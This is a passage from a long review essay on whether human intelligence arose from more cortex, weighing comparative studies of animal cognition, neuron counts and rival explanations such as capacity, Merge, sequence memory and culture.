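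Gene activity also changed, most clearly in the upper layers. Alex Starr and Hunter Fraser of Stanford University compared individual cortical cells from several species, including mice, chimpanzees and humans. Common cell types generally evolved more slowly than rare ones. Down To Earth's *Genetic changes behind human brain complexity tied to autism, schizophrenia* describes an exception, a common type of neuron in layers 2 and 3 that connects cortical areas. Its gene activity changed unusually fast in the human line, and about 100 genes thought to protect against autism are less active in it than in the same type of neuron in chimpanzees. Starr suggests a link with slower development, but he and Fraser do not know what advantage the change brought. A neuron can therefore keep its type and its place in the circuit while its working properties change, and counting repeated modules would not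 detect that change.

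## Do animals with more cortical neurons solve harder problems?

If extra cortex makes new abilities possible, as Kurzweil's second premise holds, species with more cortical neurons should be better at solving problems. Biologists can test this in living animals, but it is hard because the tasks must be fair to species with different senses and bodies, and neuron counts exist for few of the species tested. Most comparisons therefore use whole-brain size instead.

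### Self-control in 36 species

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) tested 567 mammals and birds from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food out of an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube and counted how often in ten trials the animal went to an end instead of bumping into the side. In the A-not-B task, an animal found food in container A three times, then watched an experimenter move the food from A to container B. It passed if it then looked for the food in B.

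Species with larger brains did better. Absolute brain volume accounted for 43 to 60 percent of the differences between species in cylinder scores and in the average of the two tasks. Brain volume corrected for body mass accounted for only 3 percent of the differences in the average. Among the 23 primate species, the figures were 55 to 68 percent for absolute volume and 18 to 30 percent for corrected volume. On the A-not-B task, the link with brain volume was strong only when MacLean and colleagues left out the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score. Among non-primates, they found no significant link on this task even without the elephant.

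Primate species that eat a wider variety of foods also did better. In a model that included both, brain volume and dietary variety accounted for 80 percent of the differences in performance between primates, and diet had the larger independent effect. Perhaps flexible animals try more foods, or a varied diet supplies the energy for a large brain.

Neither task is a hard problem. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that the results give little insight into how self-control evolved. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reserve the term "self-control" for cases where an animal must endure something, such as a wait for better food, to get the option it prefers. Going round a tube only requires an animal to hold back a movement. They also find that common tests of such restraint often lack validity and reliability. According to *Cats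 Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, domestic cats can score as well as great apes on the cylinder task but do worse when the cylinder is small. Some differences between species may therefore come from how well the apparatus fitted the animal.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* to see which groups did better than chance. On the A-not-B task, only anthropoids, the group that includes monkeys and apes, did so, and scores rose with brain size only within that group. This would make success on the task a new ability in the weakest sense, since other animals perform no better than chance. But rather than brain size, Dunbar and Shultz favour the explanation they were testing, a conjecture by Richard Passingham and Steven Wise that self-control depends on the frontal pole, an area at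 the very front of the brain that only anthropoids have. If that is correct, the ability came from a new area rather than from enlarging existing ones.

Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry because earlier analyses had found that doing so made no difference. But MacLean and colleagues report that, in most of their analyses, closely related species had similar scores. Anthropoids share one ancestor, so the contrast between them and the other species may reflect a single evolutionary event. Any other trait that arose on the same branch could explain the contrast equally well.

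### Three ways to rank a brain

Absolute brain size puts whales and elephants above humans. Dividing by body mass does not help much, because, as BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?* points out, a marmoset's brain is 2.7 percent of its body mass and ours is 2.0 percent. In the 1970s Harry Jerison proposed the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, which compares a brain with the one expected for a mammal of the same body mass:

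EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

Here E is brain mass and P is body mass, both in grams. The reasoning is that a larger body needs more brain tissue for sensing and control, and only the surplus is available for thinking. Humans score about 7, the highest of any mammal.

But EQ gives odd results lower in the ranking. A 3-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 65-gram brain has an EQ of about 2.6. A 120-kilogram gorilla with a 480-gram brain has an EQ of about 1.6, although gorillas do better than capuchins on most tests. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) cites this pair as a case that EQ cannot explain.

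The problem is the exponent. *A farewell to EQ* estimates it by comparing males and females of the same species, which differ in body size but presumably not in intelligence, and gets about 0.27 instead of 0.67. Dividing brain mass by body mass raised to the power 0.27 gives about 7.5 for the capuchin and 20 for the gorilla, which reverses their order. Any exponent below about 0.54 puts the gorilla first. But the new measure comes from primates and works poorly for other animals. For example, it ranks a five-tonne elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain slightly above a human.

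In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates* (2007), Robert Deaner and colleagues compared how well different measures of the brain predict general ability in groups of primates. They used estimates of ability that Deaner had pooled from many published experiments on learning, sorting and delayed response. Overall brain size predicted ability better than encephalization quotient did, and measures of the neocortex did no better than measures of the whole brain. The cortex makes up so much of a primate's brain that these last two kinds of measure rise and fall almost together, so the result is only weak evidence against a theory about cortex in particular.

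Deaner objected to correcting completely for body size, but he said in a statement from Grand Valley State University that some correction is probably needed. His reasons were that men generally have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, and that few people believe whales are cleverer than humans. *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition* (Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik, 2000) had also shown that different ways of scaling brain size can produce different results when researchers ask whether food or social life drove the evolution of primate intelligence.

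Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses of primate brains. Cognition was associated with absolute brain and neocortex size, and diet with relative size. They had to combine p-values because many papers did not report enough data to calculate effect sizes, so the result shows that an association exists but not how strong it is. They also note that experimenters have tested fewer than two dozen of the roughly 250 primate species.

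Ranking animals by number of cortical neurons gives a different order from ranking them by brain mass or EQ, because neuron density differs so much between groups of animals. The elephant ranks first by brain mass, far down the list by EQ, and between the macaque and the chimpanzee by number of cortical neurons. It came last on the A-not-B task, which none of the three rankings predicts.

### Puzzle boxes and quantities

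Carnivores do not follow the primate pattern. Researchers gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species food in steel-mesh boxes scaled to each animal's size, and 49 animals opened theirs. Species with large brains for their bodies succeeded more often, but absolute brain size on its own had no statistically significant effect. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which argues that the number of cortical neurons is a major determinant of ability, interprets the same experiment more favourably, noting that species with larger absolute brains also tended to do better.

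Neuron counts fit these results even less well. Nine of 13 bears opened the box, compared with 15 of 52 members of the cat family and 6 of 25 members of the dog family. Yet dogs have the most cortical neurons of any carnivore counted so far, and the one brown bear counted had only about as many as a domestic cat. Bears' strength and skill with their paws may have helped, although dexterity was not a significant predictor across the whole sample. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that both absolute and relative brain size predicted problem-solving in songbirds, so the disagreement between primates and carnivores does not extend to every group.

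Judging quantities is a cleaner measure because a single number describes how well an animal does it. When an animal estimates n items, its estimate varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w is the Weber fraction. An animal with a w of 0.2 can reliably tell 10 items from 12, while one with a w of 0.5 can reliably tell only 10 from 15. In *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022) estimated w for 33 species of birds and mammals from 49 studies of 672 animals, then looked for traits that predicted it, accounting for ancestry and differences between tasks.

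The density of neurons in the cortex was among the strongest predictors, together with general cognitive ability. The number of cortical neurons was not. This distinction matters because in most mammals other than primates density falls as number rises, so the two measures would rank those species in opposite orders. The comparison was not a fair one, though. Only 12 species had actual neuron counts. For other primates, Bryer and colleagues calculated the number from brain mass with the formula

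N = 37.8 million × M^0.891

where M is brain mass in grams. For these species the number of neurons is just brain mass in another form, so it could not have predicted anything that brain mass did not.

Animals with a smaller w are more precise at a task that animals with a larger w can also do. Even bees can tell four items from eight slightly better than chance. The quantity results therefore show better performance rather than a new ability, as do most of the other comparisons between species.

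### Brains enlarged on purpose

Comparing species cannot show that a larger brain causes better performance, because species differ in many other ways. Breeding experiments test this more directly. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies, and in 2013 they reported that the two lines differed in brain size by about 9 percent after two generations. They then trained the fish to find food by distinguishing two symbols from four. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females, but large-brained males had no such advantage. Breeding for larger brains also led to smaller guts and about a fifth fewer young.

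Later counts showed that large-brained females also had more neurons, roughly in proportion to brain size. The guppies are therefore good evidence that selection for a larger brain can improve learning. But guppies have no neocortex, and the difference in brain size was tiny by the standards of Kurzweil's argument. A higher score after the same amount of training may also only mean that the large-brained fish learned faster. Selection may also have favoured genes that affect learning in some other way and happen to enlarge the brain.

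Researchers can run a more specific test by adding the human gene ARHGAP11B to an animal that lacks it. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex* found that the gene increased the number of upper-layer cortical neurons in marmoset fetuses. Since no marmoset with the gene grew up, the behavioural evidence comes from mice. In 2021 Lei Xing, Wieland Huttner and colleagues described a line of mice in which the gene was active at a normal level. The mice kept a larger cortex and more upper-layer neurons into adulthood. They were less anxious than ordinary mice and had greater memory flexibility, meaning they adapted more readily when what they had learned stopped being correct.

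Ordinary mice can also relearn, so this too is an improvement in an existing ability. Lower anxiety could also explain some of the improvement, because a calmer mouse may explore more and so discover a change sooner. The brain may also have changed in ways other than gaining neurons. When another team gave mice the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls gene activity, the mice had more neurons but also different patterns of connection between cortical areas. Any improvement in such mice could come from the different connections as much as from the extra neurons.

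Enlarging the cortex can also do harm, so extra cortex has to develop properly to be useful. In earlier experiments, large doses of ARHGAP11B sometimes folded the normally smooth cortex of mice, according to the Node, a site for developmental biologists. Folding generally increases with brain size across species, but excessive folding in people is associated with intellectual disability and seizures, according to UC San Diego's *Study identifies cause for excessive folding of gyri in human cerebral cortex* (2023).

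### Differences within a species

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019 in more than 13,000 British adults, using an analysis they had specified in advance. With samples this large, the doubt is mainly about the correlation's size and cause, although Magielse and colleagues treat its existence as unsettled. At 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation, or roughly a tenth, larger than average would be expected to score less than 4 IQ points above average.

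In laboratory mice, performance does not seem to correlate with neuron number. Bryer and colleagues cite an experiment in which the number of neurons in several brain regions did not predict how well mice did on a set of tasks. They also cite an experiment in which the raccoons that did best on a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, though the extra cells may not have been neurons.

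The within-species results count against the capacity view less than they might seem to. Mice of one strain differ little in their number of neurons, whereas a human cortex has about a thousand times as many as a mouse's. Neuron number could matter greatly across species, yet other influences could easily hide its effect within a strain, especially in studies with few animals. The results do rule out a tight relation in which each extra percent of neurons reliably brings extra ability.

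### Whales, crows and parrots

Whales and dolphins don't fit the simple rule that animals with more cortical neurons solve harder problems, whichever neuron count is right. If the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, it should outperform humans. Nothing known about its behaviour suggests that it does, although hardly anyone has tested pilot whales. If the number is nearer 3 billion, as the recount of the minke whale suggests, it has about as many as a large monkey. Dolphins probably have similarly low counts by that method, yet bottlenose dolphins recognise themselves in mirrors, which most monkeys do not do without special training.

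Birds provide a different test because they have no six-layered cortex. The corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, is arranged mostly in clusters of cells. Bryer and colleagues note that one region of it does much the same job as the mammalian prefrontal cortex. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these three crow-family species did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, although a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400.

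*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes the result to the large number of neurons packed into a crow's pallium. This explanation is partly convincing. A raven has more than a billion pallial neurons, about as many as some monkeys have in their cortex, so the crows' performance is much less surprising given their neuron count than given their brain size. But a chimpanzee has several times more and did no better, probably because both scored too close to the maximum for the task to show a difference between them.

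*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* found that parrots did markedly worse than crows, though they improved with practice. Many parrots also have large numbers of pallial neurons and solve difficult problems, so either neuron number does not always predict this kind of restraint or the task does not measure it well. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports high scores in the great tit, whose brain weighs less than a gram. These results suggest that the cylinder task is a poor way to rank species. Birds also solve difficult problems without a layered cortex, so the cortical column seems less essential than the first premise supposes.

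### What a neuron count can predict

Researchers have debated this question more sharply over dinosaurs than in most work on living animals. In 2023 Suzana Herculano-Houzel used fossil skulls to estimate the number of neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex*'s forebrain, and concluded that it shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Kai Caspar and colleagues rejected both the estimate and the inference in 2024. Jensen and colleagues criticised that rejection, and Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues replied in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025).

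According to Caspar and colleagues, their opponents Jensen and colleagues accept that the total number of forebrain neurons is a useful predictor of cognition. Jensen and colleagues also hold that warm-blooded animals had to find more food to fuel their bodies and therefore evolved brains that could model their surroundings in more detail. On this view, comparing a warm-blooded dinosaur with a crocodile would be misleading. But they don't defend the estimate for *Tyrannosaurus*, because they think neither brain size nor neuron density can be determined precisely enough from fossils.

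Caspar and colleagues agree about the fossils but object more generally that neuron numbers in birds and mammals rise with body mass, so a very large animal may have many neurons simply because it is large. They add that some fish with small brains match mammals on several cognitive tests, and that most extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded show no sign of an enlarged forebrain.

The point about body mass applies to living species too. We can't tell from the total number of neurons alone how many are used to run the body. Extra neurons might still help with thinking, since an animal could acquire them for one reason and use them for another. Jensen and colleagues have the stronger case on primates, where absolute size predicts scores well, but Caspar and colleagues do on comparisons between distant groups.

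### Language with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a cerebral hemisphere in a child with severe epilepsy. Many of these children talk afterwards, even after losing the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described a boy, Alex, who could barely speak at eight and a half, when surgeons removed his diseased left hemisphere. He began to talk at nine, and by 15 he used and understood language about as well as a child of eight to ten.

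A person with one hemisphere has roughly 8 billion cortical neurons, about the estimate for a chimpanzee with two. If the number of neurons were what separated animals that speak from those that don't, Alex should not have learned to speak. The full human number is therefore not necessary for learning language. Something else about a human hemisphere, or about growing up among people who talk, must explain much of the difference.

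People who think capacity explains human ability can reasonably reply that what matters might be the size of each cortical area, not the total number of modules. The two hemispheres have largely the same layout, so losing one halves the total but leaves each remaining area as large as before, and the average human area is nearly seven times as large as a macaque's. This reply fits the fact that people with one hemisphere often score below average without losing language altogether. But anyone who makes it has to give up Kurzweil's original claim that the total number of modules explains the leap in human ability.

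## Did human abilities come from more capacity or from a new mechanism?

Alex, the boy who learned to talk after surgeons removed his left hemisphere, probably had about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so the number of neurons can't be the only thing that separates us from apes. Most researchers who study the difference have proposed a new mechanism, such as an operation for combining words or a special talent for learning from others. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue against all such proposals. They think humans store and pass on more information than other animals, and that this difference in quantity produced the other differences.

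### A general increase in capacity

By capacity, Cantlon and Piantadosi mean how much information a mind can store, and send between systems such as memory and reasoning, in a given time. They think genetic changes raised this rate in humans without adding any new mental operation. They draw three predictions from this:

1. Other animals should have some success at every task that supposedly sets humans apart.
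2. Humans should do better even on simple tests of learning and memory.
3. A modest increase in capacity should sometimes produce an ability that was missing before. For example, a learner that can hold only three letters cannot notice the repetition in ABAB.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon thinks small increases in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence. Kurzweil made a weaker claim, calling extra cortex an enabling factor.

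Much of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence concerns the speed of learning. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees reached 90 percent correct after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds took 96. (Cantlon and Piantadosi call 203 a fifth of the chimpanzees' number, but it is about an eleventh.) They argue that because the objects are arbitrary, no special faculty for language or social life should help, so the children's advantage must be general.

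The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because words could account for part of the children's lead. A four-year-old has sorted toys with adults and knows the word "same", and chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" compare relations more easily than those that haven't. The ranking of the other animals is harder to explain this way and fits the capacity theory well.

Species rank similarly in their memory for pictures. People can learn more than 2,500 new images in about five hours. Baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000, and pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000.

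In 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues published the most direct comparison of an ape and a child, a bonobo named Kanzi and a two-year-old girl. Both grew up hearing English and using a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the girl's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, while Kanzi's stayed at 1.15. Kanzi understood far more than he produced. He followed new requests such as "Put the ball on the pine needles", and he distinguished putting water in the Coke from putting Coke in the water. But he had trouble when a request named two things to fetch, such as peas and sweet potatoes.

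Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute Kanzi's errors to limited memory. The linguist Robert Truswell argued in 2017 that the same errors reflect a limit in grammar, because "the peas and the sweet potatoes" is one phrase built from two smaller ones. An animal that can't build such phrases would fail however much it could remember. We can't tell from one ape's mistakes which explanation is right. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe Kanzi as two years old, but he was about eight, so he was probably not just late to develop the ability.

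More generally, nobody can measure capacity directly. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest reaction speed, learning rate and several other measures, but warn that the results depend on the task and material. Using learning rate to measure capacity is circular if capacity is also supposed to explain learning rate. Neuron counts could provide an independent measure, but the theory ties capacity to the density of neurons in the cortex. By that standard, a squirrel monkey should have more capacity than a human, since it has more neurons under each square millimetre of cortex. The total number of neurons fits better, though it doesn't explain how Alex could talk with only about half the usual human number.

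### Memory for order

Humans may instead have evolved a better memory specifically for the order of events. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) reviewed 108 experiments with 14 species in which animals had to tell short sequences apart. In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking after stimulus A and then B, but not after BA, AA or BB. Pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85 percent correct, while people passed 95 percent within 25. In another experiment, macaques reached 70 percent after 400 trials and people reached 90 percent after 30.

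Cantlon and Piantadosi cite this review as evidence of lower capacity in animals. Ghirlanda and colleagues explain the results differently. They propose that animals don't record order at all, but keep a separate trace of each stimulus, which strengthens while the stimulus is present and then fades. If m is the strength of a trace, between 0 and 1, it changes at the rate

dm/dt = r₁(1 − m) while the stimulus is present, and dm/dt = −r₂m once it has gone

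where r₁ and r₂ are constants. Suppose the trace of a stimulus rises halfway to 1 each time the stimulus appears, and drops to a quarter of its strength while the other one is shown. After AB, the traces of A and B are then 0.125 and 0.5. They are 0 and 0.75 after BB, 0.5 and 0.125 after BA, and 0.75 and 0 after AA. If we plot each pair as a point, AB is 0.28 away from BB, 0.53 from BA and 0.80 from AA. An animal with this kind of memory should confuse AB most with BB and least with AA, and pigeons and dogs do.

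Across 68 sets of results, the model's average error was only 5.9 percentage points, although fitting the rates separately to each experiment made a close match easier. Ghirlanda and colleagues also found no significant difference between animal species in how fast they learned. This is a problem for the capacity theory, because if ability rose steadily with the number of neurons, macaques should have learned faster than rats. But the sample included only two primate species and no apes, and the tasks varied a lot, so the review could easily have missed a gradual trend.

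Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tested four bonobos on sequences of two colours. After an average of 2,370 trials the bonobos were still close to guessing, whereas five students averaged 79 percent correct after about 22 trials. One of the bonobos, Kanzi, then 39, got between 61 and 63 percent right on every type of sequence over the whole experiment, while the others scored below 50 percent on all of them. Even Kanzi's score is poor for an animal that could follow word order in spoken requests. Perhaps he learned order better when it determined what he had to do. Fading memory traces could also have helped him with the requests, since the last word would have left the strongest trace. Lind and colleagues tested the trace model directly by varying how long each stimulus lasted, but the test was uninformative because the bonobos'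 choices did not change.

*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such tasks exaggerate the gap. The experimenters dropped two items into an opaque tube. If a paper towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling out of reach, so the order mattered for a physical reason. One chimpanzee, Masindi, mastered this task after 324 trials. Children averaged 78 percent on it, but only 52 percent, about chance, on a version where the order just signalled whether a separate box held a reward. Only 11-year-olds did equally well on both.

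So part of the human lead in earlier studies probably came from understanding what the experimenter wanted. A large gap remains, since children had only 12 test trials and Masindi was the only chimpanzee to succeed. Human infants also notice some kinds of order early. In an experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, described in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, seven-month-olds learned a pattern of syllables and recognised it in new ones. Reindl and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap comes from memory for order or from memory in general.

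Defenders of the order theory also explain why most animals would be better off without such a memory. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, note that an animal that can tell n stimuli apart and remembers the last d of them in order faces nᵈ possible situations. With 100 stimuli, it faces 100 situations if it attends only to the present stimulus, but a million if it remembers the last three. Learning what to do in each would take far too long. A memory for order may therefore benefit only a species with a long childhood and plenty of help with learning.

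### Combining words

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue in *Why Only Us* (2016) that the decisive change was an operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a new unit. Merge can apply to its own output. For example, it joins "ate" and "marshmallows", then joins that unit with "Wendy" to give {Wendy, {ate, marshmallows}}. They think Merge had no halfway stage, because an operation either applies to its own output or doesn't. They therefore think a small genetic change produced Merge fairly suddenly, sometime between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago.

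People struggle to understand sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Cantlon and Piantadosi think this shows that memory limits even human grammar. A follower of Chomsky would answer that the rule for nesting clauses has no limit, since a reader with pencil and paper can work out who attacked whom.

In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno led a study of nesting with colleagues including Cantlon and Piantadosi. Macaques, American children and adults, and adults from an Amazonian people learned to touch symbols in a nested order, such as { ( ) }, and then saw new combinations. All the human groups tended to nest these as well, and children with better working memory did so more often. The macaques nested the new combinations only after extra training. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues reported that two crows did at least as well as the macaques.

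Lind and Jon-And prefer Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot's simpler explanation of the crows' behavior. During training, the last two symbols in each sequence always had a box around them, so the birds learned not to start with a boxed symbol. Given the symbols "[", "(", ")" and "]", a bird would therefore peck the two opening brackets first. If the second was "(", it had learned to peck ")" next, and because it had also learned not to repeat a symbol, only "]" remained. A bird could therefore produce a nested sequence using only a few learned associations. The macaques did a similar task, so the same objection may apply to them.

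In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls in pairs whose meaning depends on both parts, sometimes with one call modifying the other. This makes it less likely that every kind of combination arose suddenly. It is not strong evidence against Merge, because the study did not show bonobos using one pair as part of a larger combination.

### Comparing relations

In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed that only humans can reason about the roles things play, regardless of how they look. For example, people can see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although the animals look different. Crows and apes can match one pair of identical shapes with another, which Cantlon and Piantadosi count as partial success. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that an animal can pass this sort of test by judging how varied each pair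 looks, without comparing relations.

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute apes' difficulty with analogies to the need to hold four items in mind at once. They cite a scheme in which children can relate two items at age two, three at age five and four at age eleven. Yet they also suggest that children can handle four items between the ages of three and five, about when children begin to outperform apes. If the correct age is eleven, the theory cannot explain why children outperform apes years earlier.

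If limited memory makes analogies hard for apes, anything that makes an analogy easier to hold in mind should help them, and tokens for "same" do help chimpanzees. But a chimpanzee may also be matching one "same" token to another, which requires comparing objects rather than relations. It would then not need the reasoning that Penn and his co-authors think apes lack.

### Learning from others

Michael Tomasello, Joseph Henrich and others think learning from one another sets humans apart, so that knowledge builds up over generations. In 2007 Tomasello, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, children got about 74 percent right and both ape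 species scored about half that.

This is hard to reconcile with a general increase in capacity, which should have given the children a lead in both groups of tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others demands more capacity, because the learner cannot choose the pace. That might explain the children's lead in copying, but it is a less convincing explanation of their lead in following a pointing hand. The comparison also favoured the children because the experimenters were human.

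Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues found in 2012 that baboons and macaques did about as well as the apes on most of the tests. This counts against a steady rise in ability with brain size, unless the tests are too crude to show one.

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* presents Henrich's wider case. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often couldn't find food or make suitable clothing, although local people had lived there for thousands of years. The two groups differed only in what they had learned, not in brain size. Henrich also cites studies of Pacific islands that found more sophisticated fishing tools in larger populations. This is good evidence that a large cortex is not enough to produce such skills, but it doesn't explain why no other ape accumulates knowledge as humans do.

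The explanations can be separated by asking which results would favour each one over the rest.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| General capacity | Scores on tasks without language or social content rise steadily with neuron number |
| Merge | A species nests freely or not at all, and more memory makes no difference to one that cannot |
| Relational reasoning | Animals with ample memory fail whenever they cannot rely on how things look |
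| Memory for order | Animals confuse even two items in sequence but cope when they see the items together |
| Culture | Toddlers outdo apes mainly at learning from others, and abilities grow with the number of people in contact while brains stay the same size |

### Bones and tools

Fossil skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people already had brains of roughly modern size about 300,000 years ago. Much of what Kurzweil credits to the larger cortex appeared far later. The oldest known shell beads are about 140,000 years old, and the oldest dated paintings of recognisable figures, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, are at least 51,000 years old. Bone flutes go back about 40,000 years, and writing goes back little more than 5,000 years.

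A large brain did not quickly produce art and literature, though part of the apparent delay may be due to lost evidence. Wood, skin and song rarely leave traces, and speech leaves none, so people could have talked and sung long before the first surviving flute. But early writing on clay and stone survives well, so the absence of writing for nearly 300,000 years after brains reached modern size must be largely real. Brain size cannot explain why writing appeared when it did. Cantlon and Piantadosi allow for such delays because they think extra capacity started a long period in which inventions built on one another, but this makes culture part of the explanation.

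Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the rounded braincase of living people developed gradually and reached its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The brain may therefore have been reorganised after it stopped growing, although nobody knows how the change in shape affected thinking.

All living peoples can learn any language, so the capacity for language, including Merge, probably evolved before they separated. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) used genetic studies to date the first major separation to about 135,000 years ago, and other estimates are much older. Either date is well before the oldest known paintings, so we cannot use the paintings to date Merge or treat a late appearance of art as evidence for it.

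Stone tools fit the capacity theory better. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools over the past 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the count was rarely much higher than apes or untrained people manage without a tradition to build on. It then rose quickly, during a period when brains were also growing. Larger brains could have made it possible to learn longer procedures, but growing traditions could also have favoured larger brains.

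Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, used pigments and made some ornaments, but left much less that archaeologists accept as art. Their brains may have been organised differently, or their groups may have been too small and scattered to preserve inventions.

The small-brained species *Homo floresiensis* could also be evidence against the capacity theory. It lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago and had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. It made stone tools, and its discoverers believed it also hunted dwarf elephants and used fire. Later work at the cave found firm signs of fire only from about 41,000 years ago, after the species had disappeared from the site, and the hunting may have been scavenging. The tools are simple, and the bonobo Kanzi also learned to strike sharp flakes, so they don't show that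 a small brain is enough for complex abilities.

*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, less than half the modern size. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues announced that the species had buried its dead deep in the Rising Star caves and engraved the walls. María Martinón-Torres and others replied that the bodies could have reached their positions without burial, and that nobody had dated the engravings or shown who made them. Berger's team has since published a fuller case for burial, but it is still disputed. If the team is right, behaviour that many archaeologists regard as symbolic did not require a large brain.

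### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The proposed causes strengthen one another. Words let people treat a complicated idea as one item, as "aunt" does for a chain of family relations, so language increases how much someone can hold in mind. A better memory also makes it easier to learn words. Culture supplies those words, along with counting, writing and years of teaching. Over many generations, it may also favour people with brains that can learn more. Henrich believes that the need to store cultural knowledge drove the threefold growth of the human brain over the past two million years. If he's right, capacity and culture grew together, and it makes little sense to ask which of them alone produced human abilities.

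Studies of living people face the same problem, because every adult tested has both a large human cortex and a learned culture. The best evidence comes from people who lack one cultural tool. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that exact number concepts depend on number words and are not universal. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people without words for exact numbers, can match the number of objects in a row they can see but make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were. Their cortex is as large as anyone else's, so capacity alone doesn't give people exact numbers.

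Understanding false beliefs is a similar case. At about four or five, children usually begin to understand that someone else can believe something untrue. Cantlon and Piantadosi connect this with growing capacity, because other tests of relational reasoning account for 80 percent of the age-related variation in three- to five-year-olds' scores on false-belief tests. But in 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas described deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of a new sign language, with few signs for mental states. Many failed simple false-belief tests that younger signers passed. Two years later they had learned signs for "think" and "know", and their scores had improved.

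## How could more of the same parts make a new kind of computation possible?

The deaf adults in Nicaragua gained an ability without gaining any cortex, but Kurzweil's argument requires that a larger system can sometimes compute what a smaller one of the same design cannot. Mathematicians have proved this for several idealised machines when their memory or depth increases. Nobody disputes the proofs, but it is much less clear how far they apply to a brain.

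### Memory thresholds

Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example of a learner who sees the sequence ABAB. With room for only three letters in memory, the learner holds at most ABA or BAB, and neither contains a repeated pair. With room for a fourth, the learner can notice that AB has occurred twice, form the rule "repeat AB" and continue the sequence indefinitely.

Cantlon and Piantadosi support this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that produces a given sequence. The model builds rules from a few operations, such as pairing two items or repeating one. For abbabbabb, it can pair b with b, pair a with the result, and repeat the whole three times. When the rule is shorter than the sequence, the learner can use it to extend the pattern; otherwise, even an ideal learner can only memorise the letters. They compared every possible sequence with its shortest rule and found that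 rules generally become shorter than the sequences only when a learner can hold more than about four or five items in memory.

The exact threshold depends on how we measure length. If every letter, operation and number counts as one part, the rule for abbabbabb has seven parts, while the sequence has nine letters. The rule for AAAA has three parts, so it is shorter than the sequence. The rule for ABAB has five parts, so this kind of rule is shorter only once the sequence reaches ABABAB. A learner that starts with different operations would have different thresholds.

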